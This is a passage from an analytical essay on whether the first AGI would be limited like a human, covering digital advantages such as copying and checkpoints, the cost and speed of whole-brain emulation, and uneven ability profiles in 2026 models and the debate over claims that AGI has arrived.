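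The sixth is that copies can share experience. Developers can record what one copy did and train others on it. If the copies are identical, developers can also average the weight changes calculated from each copy's experience and apply the result to all of them. Genewein and colleagues caution that watching a record of someone else's decisions is sometimes not enough to learn how to make good ones.

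Their table has no entries for self-modification, motivation or freedom from bias, which take up much of Sotala's survey. Sotala wrote about hypothetical minds, while several entries in the newer table describe things that ordinary AI models already do. Those entries are better evidence about the first AGI, which will probably be able to do whatever its predecessors could.

Neither list specifies when each advantage would arrive, though Sotala comes close. He concludes that hardware advantages depend on hardware progress, copying depends on having enough hardware to run many minds, and nearly everything else depends on how easily people or the minds themselves can modify those minds. If storing a copy counts separately from running it, the advantages fall into three groups.

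| When it arrives | Advantages | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| With any software | Exact copies, pausing and resuming, going back to a saved state (a checkpoint), moving to another computer | Storage and a compatible machine |
| Only with enough hardware | Serial speed, many copies running at once, fast reading and writing, a large working memory | Chips and electricity beyond the minimum for one working system |
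| Only with the right design | Lasting memory of experience, sharing of skills, self-modification, new mental modules, perfect co-operation, freedom from human biases | Research that may be unfinished when the first AGI appears |

The argument is strongest for the advantages that any software has over a human worker, because these would hold even if the limited-human view were right about everything else. Suppose an AGI fills its owner's whole data centre, thinks at half the speed of a person and costs more than the worker it replaces. The owner could still switch it off on Friday and resume it on Monday where it left off. If its behaviour got worse in March, the owner could restore the February version. Another company with a similar data centre could run a copy without repeating the months of training.

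Checkpoints would also help researchers. Turing's experimenter had to educate a new child machine for each trial. A researcher with a saved copy can educate one machine, try a change on it, and return to the same starting point if the change fails. With enough hardware for thousands of copies, as Sotala imagines, the researcher could try thousands of changes at once and delete the versions that got worse. Copying could therefore shorten the time AI spends at a low level of ability, even if the first copies are dim.

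On their own, though, these advantages are modest. A slow AGI that never dies still does only one slow worker's work, and a thousand stored copies do nothing until somebody pays to run them. The hardware group contains most of the advantages that would change an economy, and whether the first AGI has them depends on measurable speeds and costs. The advantages that need the right design are the least certain. They also contribute the most to the more dramatic pictures of AGI, such as AI Impacts' extract from Bostrom, in which a billion copies each know everything that any of them learned in the past hour.

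### What supporters concede

The plainest disadvantage of digital machines is their energy use. Genewein and colleagues accept that analog computation, which represents quantities by continuously varying physical signals, could in principle be more efficient. A human brain runs on about 20 watts. A single Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip released in 2022, can draw 700, and a large model needs several. This comparison slightly overstates the brain's advantage, since those chips can serve many users at once. Part of the extra energy goes to forcing every signal in a digital circuit to be a clean zero or one, which is why a copy can match the original exactly.

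Genewein and colleagues also mention that a digital mind has to convert signals between analog and digital form whenever it deals with the physical world. They report a subtler worry from the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, that the machine's huge bandwidth might be a handicap. People can take in and give out so little information that they have to reduce the world to a few deep ideas to think and talk about it. A machine that can take in far more may never need to do this, and so may never learn how. Genewein and colleagues answer that models trained on human text do seem to reason with human abstractions, but they leave open whether that is enough.

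In a 2013 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher John Danaher examined how much such lists can prove. He used the name "Decisive Advantage Thesis" for the claim that AI would have significant and possibly decisive advantages over humans, and treated Sotala's survey as the evidence for it. He had doubts about two of the entries. The first was parallel processing, because some of the operations that make up intelligence may not split into parallel parts. The second was perfect co-operation, which he thought might be less simple than it sounds, because some self-interest might be useful to any very intelligent machine and even ants do not co-operate perfectly.

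Danaher still found the case reasonably powerful. His main complaint was that people use the thesis to support two larger claims, that AI will set off an explosion of ever more intelligent machines and that it will doom us. Only some kinds of advantage support either claim. Being able to restore a program from a backup, for example, doesn't make it better at designing AI. The machine view survives this criticism because it depends only on the smaller claim that the first AGI would get more work done than an equally able person. Anyone who argues from there to superintelligence has to show that more work of ordinary quality would lead to better minds.

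## Whole-brain emulation: a human mind run on a computer

Suppose someone copies an office clerk's brain into a computer. The copy has the clerk's knowledge, habits and blind spots. It makes her mistakes in mental arithmetic, even though the computer running it does nothing but arithmetic. Hofstadter expected the same of thinking programs. Only the substrate, the physical material that the mind runs on, has changed. If the copy gets more done than the clerk, the substrate must be the reason.

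A whole-brain emulation, a human mind run on a computer, is the cleanest test of whether the first AGI would have human limits. Any other AGI would differ from a person in both how it thinks and what it is made of, so it would be hard to tell which difference produced which result. An emulation is also the closest thing to a literal "limited human" that anybody has proposed building.

### Scanning, modelling and running

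The standard plan comes from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a workshop at Oxford the year before. It distinguishes a simulation, which only has to reproduce a system's outward behavior, from an emulation, which also has to reproduce the internal causes of that behavior. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on somebody's diary. Asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make one up, while an emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't.

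Emulating a brain takes three stages. First, technicians preserve a dead brain chemically, cut it into very thin slices and photograph them under microscopes that can resolve a few millionths of a millimetre. This destroys the brain. Next, software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds the synapses where neurons connect, and estimates each one's type and strength, producing an enormous database of parts. Finally, a computer updates every part in tiny time steps, passes signals between parts, and connects the emulated brain to a simulated body and surroundings.

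To emulate a brain, builders need a list of its parts, the connections between them, and the rules for how each part changes from moment to moment. They don't need to understand how the brain produces thought.

This relies on an assumption that Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. At some level of detail, whatever happens at smaller scales stops mattering, just as a programmer can ignore the voltages inside a chip and think about ones and zeros. If the brain has no such level, emulation is impossible. If it has one, its depth determines the computing bill. Most of the workshop's participants guessed that it lies somewhere in the range below, for which Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the following:

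| Level of detail | What the model tracks | Memory | Computing for human speed | Earliest year for $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network | Neurons, connections, firing | 8,000 terabytes | 10¹⁸ FLOP per second | 2019 to 2042 |
| Electrophysiology | Also voltages, currents and ion channels in each part of a neuron | 10,000 terabytes | 10²² FLOP per second | 2033 to 2068 |
| Metabolome | Also the concentrations of many chemicals | 1 million terabytes | 10²⁵ FLOP per second | 2044 to 2087 |

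The largest of these computing figures is the product of about 10¹⁸ quantities to track, a thousand operations to update each one, and ten thousand updates per simulated second. The range of years comes from two trends in the price of computers.

The bottom row requires ten million times as much computing power as the top row, enough to change the answer to this report's question. An Nvidia H100 chip does about 67 trillion operations per second of the kind that brain models need. An emulation would therefore need about 15,000 such chips at the spiking level, 150 million at the electrophysiological level, and 150 billion at the metabolome level. According to one forecast, the world's AI chips will be equivalent to 40 million H100s by the end of 2026. If all of them ran a single emulation, it would think at about a quarter of human speed at the electrophysiological level, while at the metabolome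 level it would take ten years to simulate one day of thought.

Sandberg and Bostrom expected even early emulations to run at close to human speed. Most large brain simulations of their time ran a hundred to a thousand times slower than biology, but they attributed this to scientists' tendency to choose the biggest model their computer can handle. A team racing to build the first emulation would probably do the same, so it might also run slowly.

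### Would an emulation count as AGI?

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, set out the argument from emulation in numbered premises, which in slightly shortened form are:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, unless something prevents it, there will be AI before long.

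Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, so strictly speaking a perfect copy of someone below average would not qualify. "Before long" means within centuries. Disasters, a lack of interest, or deliberate efforts to stop AI might prevent it.

Some philosophers reject the first premise, or the idea that a computer could do what the brain does. J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine, and the physicist Roger Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that the argument doesn't depend on the AI being an ordinary computer. If the brain relies on special physical processes, engineers could build a machine that relies on them too. His conclusion would then still hold, but the machine view might not, since such a mind might be as hard to copy as one of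 Hinton's analog machines.

John Searle and Ned Block accept that an emulation might behave like a person but doubt that it would have a mind. Chalmers, like Morris and colleagues, measures intelligence by behaviour and so sets this doubt aside.

The second premise now looks weakest. Chalmers supports it partly by arguing that computers can simulate the physics of any machine as closely as we like. That may be true in principle, but Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking a brain's individual molecules at human speed would take 10⁴³ FLOP per second. Emulation is practical only if most of that detail is irrelevant.

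Chalmers also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so he argues for a mind as intelligent as a person's without saying how fast it would run. He does describe how speed might grow. If human-level minds took two years of their own time to design chips twice as fast, and then ran on those chips, the next doubling would take one calendar year, the one after that six months, and so on. Without physical limits, speed would become infinite after four years. Manufacturing would break this pattern long before physical limits did, because chip factories don't run faster when the designers do.

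### The two-million figure

The writer Calum Chace has made the best-known numerical argument that an emulation could be fast. Signals typically travel at about 200 million metres per second in a computer and about 100 metres per second in fast nerves. From this ratio, he concludes that an AGI made by emulating a brain could operate two million times faster than a human. At that rate, it would do a year's thinking in about 16 seconds.

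The arithmetic is right, but the ratio compares signal speeds. Thinking would not speed up by the same factor, because signal travel time is not the only delay in thought and the computer would be bigger than the brain.

A human brain is about 17 centimetres long, so a fast nerve signal can cross it in less than two milliseconds. Yet Zanichelli and colleagues report that neurons in the human cortex typically fire only 0.5 to 4 times a second when nothing much is happening. Much of the time that thinking takes must therefore be spent on something other than sending signals across the brain, such as neurons adding up their inputs.

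The computer is also much larger than a skull. A signal at Chace's speed takes half a microsecond to cross a data centre 100 metres wide. A nerve signal takes about 3,000 times as long to cross the brain, but the greater distance still removes most of the computer's advantage in signal speed, even before counting the time it spends calculating.

A computer emulating a brain needs enough capacity to carry the brain's messages as well as fast connections, since speed helps little if messages have to queue. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* measures the brain by how many messages it sends along its connections each second, and treats that rate as the minimum a computer would have to handle to simulate the brain's wiring and firing.

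The most detailed estimate of a realistic speed is in djbinder's LessWrong essay *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026). Its figures are rough, and djbinder worked out many of them with Anthropic's model Claude. They assume that the computer has to update the neurons for every 100 microseconds of brain time, and that all the chips must finish one step before any can start the next. At human speed, each step can take 100 microseconds. At five times human speed, it can take 20, which is feasible. At ten times, it can take only 10, but the calculation for the neurons alone takes about 11. At a hundred times, the chips would have one microsecond per step, which is about how long a message takes to cross the network and come back.

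The essay's limit is therefore about five times human speed, compared with Chace's two million. Hardware designed for the purpose might do a lot better. But if the chips had to synchronise at every step, running two million times faster than a human would leave 50 trillionths of a second per step. A signal would use all of that time to travel one centimetre, leaving none for arithmetic.

Chace concedes that the first emulation might well start out at the same speed as the brain it was modelled on. He thinks it would then improve, because its creators could experiment with its architecture and give it extra hardware. So his argument is better read as a claim about what emulations might become than about what the first one would be like.

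### Copied workers and rested ones

Two other arguments don't depend on an emulation thinking faster than a person. Hanson developed one, an economic argument, in papers from 1994 and 2008 that Sotala summarises.

Suppose an emulation costs $10 an hour to run and can earn $40. Somebody will make another copy for the $30 hourly profit. As copies multiply, they compete for the same work and the wage falls, until it is close to $10 and people stop making more. The copies would come mostly from whichever suitable mind would accept the lowest pay. Each would be poor, although together they could control a great deal of wealth. Hanson pictured billions of them living in the volume of one skyscraper.

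This argument requires cheap hardware, but not a clever emulation. A copy of the clerk would be enough, provided it is good at the job and willing to work for little. If the copy costs $40,000 an hour to run, nobody will make a second one to do clerical work, and the clerk's wage is safe for the time being. By the same reasoning, emulation would transform the economy below a certain price and have hardly any effect above it.

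An emulation would get tired, bored and burnt out as people do, because it copies a human brain. Sotala reports Carl Shulman's (2010) point that the owner could save the emulation when it was rested and keen, and let it work until it began to tire. The owner could then delete it and start again from the saved state, so that it never worked while worn out.

Each restart also erases whatever the emulation learned that day, which would matter far more for managing a project than for reading contracts. Shulman also considered editing out the effects of fatigue directly, which would keep the memories but require much more knowledge of the brain. For instance, an emulation might alter itself to mimic the effects of a drug or an operation.

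An emulation might also object to being deleted every evening, since it has a human personality and most people would not agree to that. Sotala doubts that emulations would co-operate any better than people do today, so copying the clerk a thousand times would not produce a thousand perfectly loyal colleagues. Emulations would keep these human limits even though they run on a computer.

### Slow, expensive and possibly impaired

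On djbinder's figures, the first emulations would be close to what the limited-human view predicts. The essay starts from a fairly detailed model that divides each neuron into five parts and would need 1.4×10¹⁹ FLOP per second to run at human speed. Almost all of that computation simulates synapses. Better programming could cut the requirement by a factor of ten or more, mainly by skipping idle synapses. Memory then becomes the bottleneck. The emulation's 170 trillion synapses take up several million gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds only 80, so one emulation would occupy 10,000 to 40,000 of them.

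At $2 an hour per chip, running an emulation on 20,000 chips costs $40,000 an hour. If it runs at one to five times human speed, the equivalent of one hour of human thinking costs $8,000 to $40,000, compared with about $200 for an hour of a senior professional's time. All the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run about 2,000 emulations, and 1% of those chips could run about 20.

So the clerk's emulation could be copied in theory, but hardly anyone could afford to do it. If the cost fell fourfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for AI workloads, the gap with the senior professional would close in roughly three to four years. The cost of emulation might fall more slowly, because part of the estimated decline comes from better AI algorithms, and a faithful copy of a brain leaves less freedom to change the algorithm.

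The emulation might also think worse than the original. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds to signals over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days, which is how a brain learns. According to the essay, small chemical changes can have large effects on these processes. Benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives, impair memory formation, as does a bad night's sleep. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning might therefore resemble the original person after years on some drug, or be "effectively drunk or insane".

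If the builders left out these rules, the copy could talk sensibly for seconds or perhaps minutes but would never remember anything new. It is the only kind of limited human in this debate that would be more limited than the person it was based on.

Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that emulation has a sharp threshold. As the technology improves, emulations go quite suddenly from running badly to running well. Emulation would then be an exception to Christiano's argument that weak versions come first, because a half-accurate model of a genius is not a person of average ability and may be only noise. The two ideas could both be right if small errors impair the mind and only large ones leave no mind at all. But the threshold makes a long period of dim but usable emulations less likely.

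### Flies, mice and people

In 1986, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, became the first animal whose wiring scientists had mapped completely. Forty years later, the best computer models of the worm reproduce basic movements. Zanichelli and colleagues rated brain models of several species on ten measures of realism and found none that scored well on all of them. They estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

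The fruit fly is the most advanced case. Scientists published a complete wiring map of a female's brain in 2024. *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map is advancing neuroscience* (Januszewski and Jain, September 2026) announced a map of a male's brain and central nervous system, which has about 166,000 neurons. Google made the map with the Janelia research campus and other partners.

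In March 2026 a San Francisco company, Eon Systems, used one of these maps to connect a model of 139,255 fly neurons to a simulated body. *The Fly in the Machine* (Nexithon Technologies, 2026) reports that the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, and that none of the movement is a recording. Each neuron is a very simple unit that adds up its inputs, leaks some of the total away, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The model has no rules for changing its connections, so the simulated fly can't form memories, whereas real flies learn from rejection in courtship and from losing fights.

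Claims that somebody has "uploaded" a fly are exaggerated. After the release of the male map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing the video games *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) reports that most of those whose code he could find did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had trained so heavily on one song that it could not play others, and it made little use of what it saw.

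Researchers have mapped only fragments of mammal brains. The largest detailed map of mouse brain that Zanichelli and colleagues list covers one cubic millimetre, about 0.2 percent of the brain, and contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* claims that the company has since scanned 1.81 cubic millimetres and now scans another cubic millimetre every month. At that pace, scanning a whole mouse brain would take about 40 years and a human brain about 100,000 years, although Eon expects to get faster. The largest human sample is also about one cubic millimetre. Software found about 16,000 cells in it, but people had fully checked only 104 of them by the time the 2025 report came out.

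Existing simulations on the scale of a human brain do not copy any particular person. A Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of a cerebellum, the part of the brain that co-ordinates movement, at a speed 578 times slower than real time. China's Digital Twin Brain project simulated 86 billion neurons on about 14,000 graphics chips, 65 to 119 times slower than real time. Both used simplified neurons and filled in the wiring from statistics and medical scans, so they show what computers can handle but very little about what an emulated person would be like.

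The cost of mapping a brain's wiring is falling. *Building Brains on a Computer*, by Schons, cites a 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust that estimated it would cost $200 million to $300 million to image a whole mouse brain and $7 billion to $21 billion to have people check the result. AI has since taken over much of the checking, and Zanichelli and colleagues now estimate that checking costs about the same as imaging. A wiring map does not show how each neuron behaves, though, and that is a harder problem. In a worm or a fish, researchers can record the neurons at work and fit the model to the recordings. Zanichelli and colleagues think it will probably never be possible to record every neuron in a human brain, so scientists will have to infer behaviour from structure, which nobody yet knows how to do.

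### If machine learning gets there first

Hardly anyone expects the first AGI to be an emulation. Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away. Schons, quoted by djbinder, gives the late 2040s as an optimistic date and says it could take 20 to 50 years longer. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* gives Anders Sandberg's median estimate as 2064. AI is advancing much faster than brain emulation. djbinder thinks that even with an AGI's help, a human emulation would probably take more than a year, because neurons grown for experiments need months to mature and someone would have to test the method on mice first.

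The argument from emulation therefore can't be used to forecast what the first AGI will be like, but it is still useful as a thought experiment. If a faithful emulation of an ordinary clerk could be saved, restored and duplicated, then being no cleverer than the clerk would not prevent an AGI trained by machine learning from being copied in the same way.

Emulation is a less reliable guide to an AGI's speed and cost, and probably too pessimistic. An emulation has to simulate every synapse, including those that regulate breathing or control the left foot, while the designers of an AGI can use any method that works. djbinder's essay cites Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate that matching what the brain does takes 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. This is about one ten-thousandth of what the essay's detailed brain model requires before any savings in computation. The chips for one emulation could also run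 between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model. An AGI could still be expensive for a different reason, such as making hundreds of attempts at every task.

Emulation is also a poor guide to the quality of the first AGI's thinking. The clerk's copy would have the usual human mix of abilities. If she can draft a contract, she can also remember a conversation from last week and notice that a colleague is upset. A system that learned from text and automatically graded problems could be brilliant at drafting contracts but hopeless at remembering last week's conversation.

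## The case that the first AGI would be uneven, unlike any human

People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Someone who can prove a new theorem can almost certainly also book a train and notice when she has lost a game of tic-tac-toe, so it makes sense to describe a person as having low, ordinary or high ability. People who hold the limited-human view or the machine view tend to describe AI in the same way, as a mind at roughly one level. The uneven view is that an AI has no such level, because its ability at one task is a poor guide to its ability at another.

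### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic version of this idea in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He observed that it was fairly easy to get a computer to play checkers like an adult, but extremely hard and perhaps impossible to give it the eyesight and balance of a one-year-old. The idea that tasks people find difficult are often easy for machines, and vice versa, became known as Moravec's paradox.

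Moravec attributed this to evolution. Natural selection has been improving sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning is very recent. We can cross a room easily because we inherit excellent machinery that works without our noticing, while long division feels hard because we have to use machinery that evolved for something else. So how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how much computation it needs.

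The paradox in its original form matters less for AGI than it seems to, because Morris and colleagues count only non-physical tasks. A program could meet their definition without being able to pick up a cup. But something similar may apply to mental work. Language models learn largely from text, and people seldom write down what everyone finds obvious, or what they have learned from a year in a particular office. The abilities that models lack may therefore again tend to be ones that people hardly notice having.

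### Barak's argument

The computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023), in *The shape of AGI*, applied the idea to language models. He mainly argued that AI systems will be incomparable to humans even after AGI arrives, and that this period may last longer than it takes to reach AGI. He used "AGI" to mean, roughly, a system that performs above the median on most tasks in most jobs that people can do remotely.

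Barak was replying to an argument based on chess and Go, where programs went quickly from novice level to beating everyone. By that argument, if a language model works like a novice today, a model two or four times the size might outperform everyone in every intellectual job.

He gave two reasons to doubt it. The first was that ability seemed to grow with the logarithm of computing power, so each tenfold increase adds about the same amount. By the estimate he used, GPT-4 cost 100 times as much to train as GPT-3.5, yet he compared the gap between them to the gap between a college student and a high-school student, not the gap between a human and a chimpanzee. The second was that general intelligence has no single score like a chess rating. A model that does a job half as well as a person will probably be better than the person at some parts and much worse at others. Making the model bigger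 will improve the parts by different amounts.

Barak attributed this mixture to how language models are made. They learn from the writing of millions of people and retain far more than any one person could read. GPT-4 could score above the median on the advanced exams that American high-school students take, but it played tic-tac-toe badly and didn't recognise when it had lost. Barak expected developers to fix some failures of this kind, but he thought the underlying difference would last because models are not "silicon humans" and there is no reason to expect them to end up with a human's mixture of skills.

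The argument about mixtures has held up better than the argument about slow growth. Barak assumed that the computing power a very large investment can buy, allowing for better algorithms, would rise tenfold every five to ten years. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing costs fall fourfold each year, which would produce the same rise in about 20 months. If ability does grow with the logarithm of computing power, the period in which AI and humans are incomparable could be three to six times shorter than Barak thought, but faster growth wouldn't make an AI's abilities rise together.

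### Five abilities and one threshold

How uneven the first AGI is depends partly on what people agree to call AGI. Take five abilities and score each one so that a typical human gets 100. Suppose an AI starts at 20 in all of them and then improves steadily, but at a different rate in each. With some invented rates, the scores come out like this:

| Ability | Points gained each year | Year 4: average reaches 100 | Year 5⅓: three of the five reach 100 | Year 10: all five reach 100 |
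|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40 | 180 | 233 | 420 |
| Programming | 25 | 120 | 153 | 270 |
| Writing | 15 | 80 | 100 | 170 |
| Office work | 12 | 68 | 84 | 140 |
| Learning on the job | 8 | 52 | 63 | 100 |

If AGI is defined by the average score across the five abilities, it arrives in year 4. By then the AI is far better than people at mathematics, but it is worse at three of the five abilities and learns about half as well as they do. Requiring it to match people on all five delays AGI until year 10, when its mathematics score is more than four times the human one. Under either definition, the first AGI's scores differ from a human's.

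The score of 420 shouldn't be taken literally, since nobody knows what it would mean to be four times as good at mathematics. The dates are easier to interpret. The AI passes 100 in mathematics in year 2, so by the time it meets the strictest definition of AGI, it has been better than people at mathematics for eight years.

The weakest part of the example is the assumption that the rates never change. Developers have good reason to work on whatever is holding their systems back. Suppose that from year 4 they triple the rate of progress in learning on the job, to 24 points a year. All five abilities then reach 100 by year 6⅔ instead of year 10, with office work last. Mathematics is at 287 by then, so the gap is smaller but still very large.

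The first AGI would have a human-like profile only if its abilities reached human level at almost the same time, or if something held the leading ones at that level until the others caught up. Learning by imitating humans could have held them there, since it tends to limit abilities to human level, but reinforcement learning has weakened that limit, mostly in mathematics and programming. This should make the profile more uneven, because the abilities that were already ahead are the easiest to improve further.

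Genewein and colleagues use two kinds of threshold. Their discussion draws on a theoretical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could set and gives simpler tasks more weight. A high score on some tasks can therefore make up for a low score on others, as in the year 4 column. Their working definition of AGI, the median human level on most cognitive tasks, is closer to the middle column. This fits their expectation that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. They add that a system's abilities and progress in AI may both be "jagged".

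The definition of AGI in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* belongs in the year 10 column. ARC Prize, a foundation that tests how well AI copes with unfamiliar problems, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. An AGI that met this definition would have no weak spots, so it would probably be very far above humans in its best subjects.

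### The profile of a 2026 model

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is a good test of the view that the first AGI would be uneven, because OpenAI published the model's results on a wide range of tasks.

The model is clearly better at mathematics than most humans. For more than a decade, the best result on small gaps between prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs are at most 246 apart. The mathematician Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model then helped lower it to 186. It also improved a term in a bound on unusually large gaps, which nobody had done in over 80 years. Genewein and colleagues list similar feats by other AI systems, including a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum speed-ups. They also mention that AI rewrote a 500,000-line program in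 a different programming language in under two weeks.

Astra's scores get lower as the tasks look more like ordinary employment. OpenAI's figures for Astra and for GPT-5.6 Sol, its previous leading model, include these:

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known software flaws into working attacks | 100% | 78.5% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | 97.6% | 83.0% |
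| OSWorld 2.0 | Carry out tasks on a desktop computer | 72.6% | 65.7% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete complex professional tasks | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | Automate office processes | 41.4% | 18.1% |

These percentages aren't on the same scale. OpenAI gives no human score for AutomationBench, so Astra's 41.4 percent doesn't show how it compares with an office worker, who might score lower. OpenAI was also concerned that models might have seen the older software flaws in ExploitBench during training, which could inflate their scores, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. Astra scored 39 percent on that version, though the newer flaws may also have been harder to exploit.

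The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that *Fortune* compared saved copies of the launch page and found that five figures had changed after publication. One was a rival model's FrontierMath score, which fell by nearly ten points.

The Remote Labor Index gives better evidence because it compares AI directly with professionals. It consists of 240 real freelance projects worth an average of $600 each. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, human judges compare the AI's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the percentage of projects where the AI's work is at least as good. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports a highest score of 15.8 percent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. In OpenAI's table, the same model solves 87.8 percent of the FrontierMath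 Tier 4 problems. It would be hard to find a person who can do research mathematics at that level but can't do satisfactory work on about five in six freelance projects.

The weaker abilities are improving quickly. The best score on the Remote Labor Index was 2.5 percent when the test came out, about eight months before Fable 5's result, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Astra more than doubled its predecessor's score on AutomationBench. Its gain on FrontierMath looks smaller partly because a model that already scores 83 percent has little room left to improve on the test. The weak abilities can therefore seem to be catching up when the strong ones are still improving beyond what the tests measure. Results like the one on prime gaps suggest this is happening in mathematics.

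AI is also uneven in how reliably it does long jobs. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on Astra, says that AI can do jobs of up to 12 hours on its own with a 50 percent success rate, but only up to 70 minutes with an 80 percent success rate.

Some fall in the success rate is inevitable, because a longer job gives a worker more chances to make a mistake. But if the AI were equally likely to fail in every hour of work, a 50 percent chance of finishing a 12-hour job would imply an 80 percent chance of finishing one of almost four hours. The actual figure is 70 minutes, less than a third of that. One likely reason is that some short jobs contain a step the AI can't do. The success rate of a steady but slightly careless human worker would fall much more gradually.

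Genewein and colleagues write that current models are clearly weak at retaining what they learn after training, working with very long texts and planning robustly. Huxiu reports that other researchers at Google DeepMind reached a similar judgement. They found that leading models beat most people at mathematics, factual memory and recognising patterns, but fell behind people at learning from new experience, keeping track of a long conversation and understanding social situations.

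OpenAI's table includes no test of controlling a robot, so the launch results don't show how Astra compares with people at the tasks Moravec had in mind.

### "AGI has arrived"

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, presented Astra to reporters on 3 September. He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Fried (2026) in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Siegler reports that when asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". The term used to have legal consequences because Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. Huxiu notes that a revised agreement in April 2026 replaced this condition with fixed dates.

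A few days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived" (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was his second such announcement of the year. The usual objection, as in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*, is that he has chips to sell. Astra's training had used more than 100,000 graphics chips of the kind Nvidia makes. Huang may still be right, but his financial interest makes his word weak evidence.

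OpenAI's leaders also disagreed with each other. Huxiu reports that about a week before the launch, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was not quite at AGI, but that by the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Around the same time, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was 80 percent of the way there.

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither Brockman nor Huang named a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The Society, which runs a research conference on AGI, checked Astra against tests that researchers have proposed, including Turing's imitation game, one in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar home, and Nils Nilsson's employment test, which asks whether machines can do the jobs people are paid to do. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and said that success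 at eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society found evidence about Astra on several proposed dimensions of intelligence, but nobody had tested it directly on others.

It also warned against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI's proof concerning the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, came from a more capable internal model, and Astra formalised and checked it. An ability profile that combines the best result in each field from several models describes a machine that doesn't exist, with fewer weaknesses than any real one.

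Several experts rejected the claims. ARC Prize had given Astra either 62.7 or 99.9 percent on its puzzle games, depending on how the test software handled the model's earlier reasoning, but said it was not claiming Astra was AGI. ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web. In Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026), the AI researcher Toby Walsh expected people to find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, said no definition is stable enough to settle the question. She wants to know which humans OpenAI means when it describes AGI as generally smarter than humans, and at which tasks.

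Walsh and Brockman could agree about everything Astra can and can't do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. Walsh's comment sets the standard at every human cognitive ability, as in the year 10 column, while OpenAI's charter sets it at only most economically valuable work. Both standards favour the uneven view. Under Brockman's looser standard, the first AGI has obvious gaps. If people wait until Walsh can find nothing that an eight-year-old does better, the system will have been proving new theorems for years before it counts as AGI.

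### When the weakest ability limits the job

Someone who prefers the limited-human view can accept all this and reply that employers pay for finished work. Suppose a job needs all five abilities in the earlier example and the result is only as good as the weakest of them. In year 4 the AI would do the job at a level of 52, and its superb mathematics would not raise that level. It would reach 100 in year 10 and only 108 a year later, because its performance would improve no faster than its ability to learn. To an employer, the AI would look much like a limited human who is slowly getting better.

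Some evidence supports the reply. Huxiu describes a shop in San Francisco that an AI ran by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, carelessly approved staff leave, and lost $62,000 in its first four months. Being better at mathematics would not have helped it pay the rent on time. Barak made a similar point about self-driving cars, which could handle 90 or even 99 percent of situations long before anyone could trust them without supervision. He expected that many jobs, too, would see a long delay between a system that can do 90 percent of the tasks and one that employers use widely.

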